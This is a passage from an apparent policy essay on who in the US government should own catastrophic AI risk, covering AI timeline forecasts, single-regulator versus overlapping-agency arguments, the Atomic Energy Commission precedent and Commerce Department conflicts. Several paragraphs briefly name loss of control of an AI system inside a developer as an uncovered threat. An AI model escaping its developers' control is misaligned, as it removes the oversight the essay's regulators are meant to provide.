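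Public attention to AI should shorten the wait for a first step toward a designated owner, but it also attracts opponents. The asteroid search was underfunded for years mainly because few people cared about it, while a strong AI regulator could fail because the many people who care include rich opponents. The publication Transformer expects campaign spending on AI in 2028 to far exceed what groups spent on the 2026 elections.

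### Decades against years

For asteroids, a legal duty took 25 years and a dedicated office took 36. At the same pace, AI would get a legal duty in 2048 and an office in 2059, counting from May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Counting from the publication of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, the dates would be 2039 and 2050.

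The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much less time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development substantially. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

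Their main evidence came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of their own model had put the chance of a multiplier that high by November 2026 at less than 4 percent. Several simpler methods, such as extending the recent trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI can do, put the arrival of the automated researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

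There are reasons to be cautious about these forecasts. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in the group's best-known scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. Forecasts that change this quickly could change back, but this year's revisions have mostly been toward faster progress.

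In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) dispute how much follows from such trends. They say AI has improved rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, and that the gap between these and open-ended tasks is widening. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. They also expect people and organizations to adapt more slowly than the technology improves. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of them published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that in fields where safety is critical, the use of AI can lag decades behind its invention.

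Slow adoption would give a regulator time to deal with harms that spread as hospitals, banks and armies adopt AI. It would help much less with loss of control inside a developer, as in the Medicare breach.

The dispute affects the choice of law. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until about July 2028, after the automated researcher is expected to arrive. Only the emergency power to halt a model would take effect in time, so the government would have to rely on that power and its existing export controls. If progress is much slower, the country will have paid for a regulator a few years early, which is a small loss.

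Passing a law quickly carries a risk, because a weak law can last. Congress has never changed its 2005 goal for the asteroid search, even after Chelyabinsk. Hashim fears that a law like Anthropic's draft would use up the current political opportunity and prevent a stronger law.

### One owner or several

The first argument for a single owner is that several agencies can each do their assigned work competently while nobody handles the rest, as happened with the medical stockpile and asteroid radar. For AI, the most serious gap in Washington is that no agency is responsible for the risk of losing control of an AI system inside a company. An official responsible for the whole risk would have to cover that too. Someone also has to settle disputes between departments during an emergency.

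Critics of a single owner point out that concentrating responsibility creates a single point of failure. Companies can win over one agency more easily than ten, Congress can cut off its funding, and a president can leave it without staff, as happened to the White House pandemic office. In 1995 Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on technology. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, but the office has had no staff since.

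The political scientist Martin Landau made the general case for overlap in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He had been on a plane whose rudder failed, and the pilot landed it safely using other controls. Landau argued that reformers who want to remove every duplicate agency would never accept an aircraft built without backups. He saw federalism and the separation of powers as similar safeguards.

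Suppose that three bodies each examine a model and that each has a 1 in 10 chance of missing a serious danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

But if half of each body's errors have a common source, such as misleading information from the developer, all three will miss the danger at least 5 percent of the time, 50 times as often. Overlap works best when the bodies use different tests and sources. Even then, people may relax if they expect others to catch a mistake. Another political scientist, Scott Sagan, warned of this with extra guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004).

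Landau's argument requires several bodies to cover the same danger, so it only partly defends the present arrangement for AI. If each body covers a different part, all of them have to succeed, and three bodies that each independently succeed 90 percent of the time will all succeed only about 73 percent of the time. Federal agencies overlap somewhat on hacking, but they barely cover loss of control at all.

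The economist Elinor Ostrom gave a different argument for having many bodies. She and her colleagues studied police forces in American cities in the 1970s and found that small and medium-sized departments generally patrolled at least as well as large ones, while crime laboratories benefited from being larger. She called systems with many independent decision-makers "polycentric." In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), she argued that cities, states and countries should act without waiting for a global treaty.

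California chose to regulate catastrophic AI risk before Congress did, which fits her advice. However, residents can see whether the local police are doing a good job, and cities can copy each other's successes, but neither works well for a disaster that has never happened. Her distinction between patrols and laboratories may be more useful. Testing advanced models requires scarce specialists and expensive computing, so it probably belongs in one large body, while many states can receive incident reports and enforce the law.

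Kapoor and colleagues would put less weight on controlling developers. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they want resilience, which they call the most neglected defense, to become central. Resilience involves hospitals, banks, water utilities and many other organizations that no AI regulator supervises. Their view therefore implies that a single regulator could own only part of the job, though they do not argue against having one. Their argument is strong when applied to AI-assisted hacking, because owners of computer systems can repair weaknesses and recover from attacks, but weaker when applied to a loss of control from which nobody could recover.

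These positions conflict less than they seem to. One official can answer for the whole risk while several bodies keep the power to check, and the official's first duty could be to tell Congress every year which parts nobody covers. The positions do conflict over state laws. The members of Congress who introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026 wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Companies can fairly complain about having to follow different reporting rules in every state. But if a federal owner replaces the states' powers and then loses its staff, nobody is left to catch mistakes. All three current bills would leave stronger state laws in force, which avoids this problem.

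### The Atomic Energy Commission and the Commerce Department

Congress has already tried putting one agency in charge of both promoting a dangerous technology and making it safe. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and protect the public from accidents. The two duties conflicted. In the mid-1960s, scientists working for the commission found that the worst possible reactor accident could do much more damage than the commission had reported in 1957. The commission did not release this finding until 1973. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, engineers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted its rules for cooling an overheating reactor.

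In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and moved its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its research and development to a separate agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

The split removed the formal conflict but did not make the regulator vigilant. Four years after the regulator opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission of inquiry found that the regulator still had some of the old attitudes, and recommended replacing its five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept five commissioners but gave their chairman more power. Critics later said the regulator was so cautious that hardly anyone could build a reactor. In 2024 Congress ordered it to rewrite its mission so that its licensing would not needlessly limit the benefits of nuclear power.

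The three AI bills would all put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. In late 2025 the department was collecting suggestions from companies for a program to export American AI, and CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, expected the department to use them in the program's final design. CAISI also has a conflict of interest, because when the administration renamed it in 2025, it gave the office the task of guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation as well as testing their models.

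The Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026, even though it also promotes AI exports. A more likely danger than inaction is that a regulator within the department would be firm with companies out of favor and lenient with those whose exports the department wanted to increase. Published standards, independent funding, and a head whom the commerce secretary could not dismiss would reduce this danger.

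Moving the regulator to another existing agency could still leave it with a conflict of interest. The Energy Department has laboratories with long experience of dangerous technology, but CSET reports that it is also building nine supercomputers with technology companies. The Defense Department wants to use AI. The Federal Trade Commission is formally independent, but *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that its chairman helps lead the president's task force. He therefore works with companies that his own agency is investigating. A new independent agency would have the fewest conflicts, but it would start with no staff. Congress could instead place the regulator inside Commerce at first and set a date for separating it. Without a date, separation could take a long time, as it did with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power for 20 years.

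### Three possible paths

Congress might designate an owner for catastrophic AI risk before a disaster, only after one, or never. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the first signs of which is likely should appear soon afterwards.

| Path | Signs in Congress | Signs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Designation by law before a disaster | Several Republicans join when sponsors reintroduce the bills, and appropriators give the regulator its own budget line | The president endorses a regulator, and CAISI hires many more specialists |
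| Designation after a disaster | Members who ignored the bills adopt their text within weeks | The president puts one official in charge, and developers stop opposing binding rules |
| Continued division | Bills clear committees but do not reach the floor | The White House announces more voluntary promises, and more states pass their own laws |

Responsibility for AI risk seems most likely to stay divided in 2027, mainly because the president can veto a bill and has so far preferred voluntary agreements. The task force's 120 days end on February 12, 2027. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan, so a recommendation for a regulator with legal powers would be a significant change. The companies' own deadlines come earlier, on December 31 and January 31. If a company misses one and nothing happens, that will show that the task force can't make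 developers act.

Designating an owner before a disaster would probably require a bargain in which the AI industry accepts a regulator in exchange for relief from some state laws. The space weather law passed after its sponsors added something that companies wanted. Good signs that the bargain had created more than a nominal owner would be a start date well before July 2028, power over models that companies use internally, and an appropriation in the first year.

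A disaster would remove much of the opposition, but Congress might then design the regulator around that disaster, much as the White House built its June 2026 testing order around hacking. After a catastrophe with a biological weapon, for example, the new regulator could largely neglect loss of control. A smaller incident might weaken the opposition enough, as the Medicare breach may in Australia, and would leave more time to think.

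Congress could also make the division worse. If it overrode state laws without creating a federal regulator, it would remove most of the legal duties in the United States that now address catastrophic risk from AI, and that risk would come much closer to having no owner.
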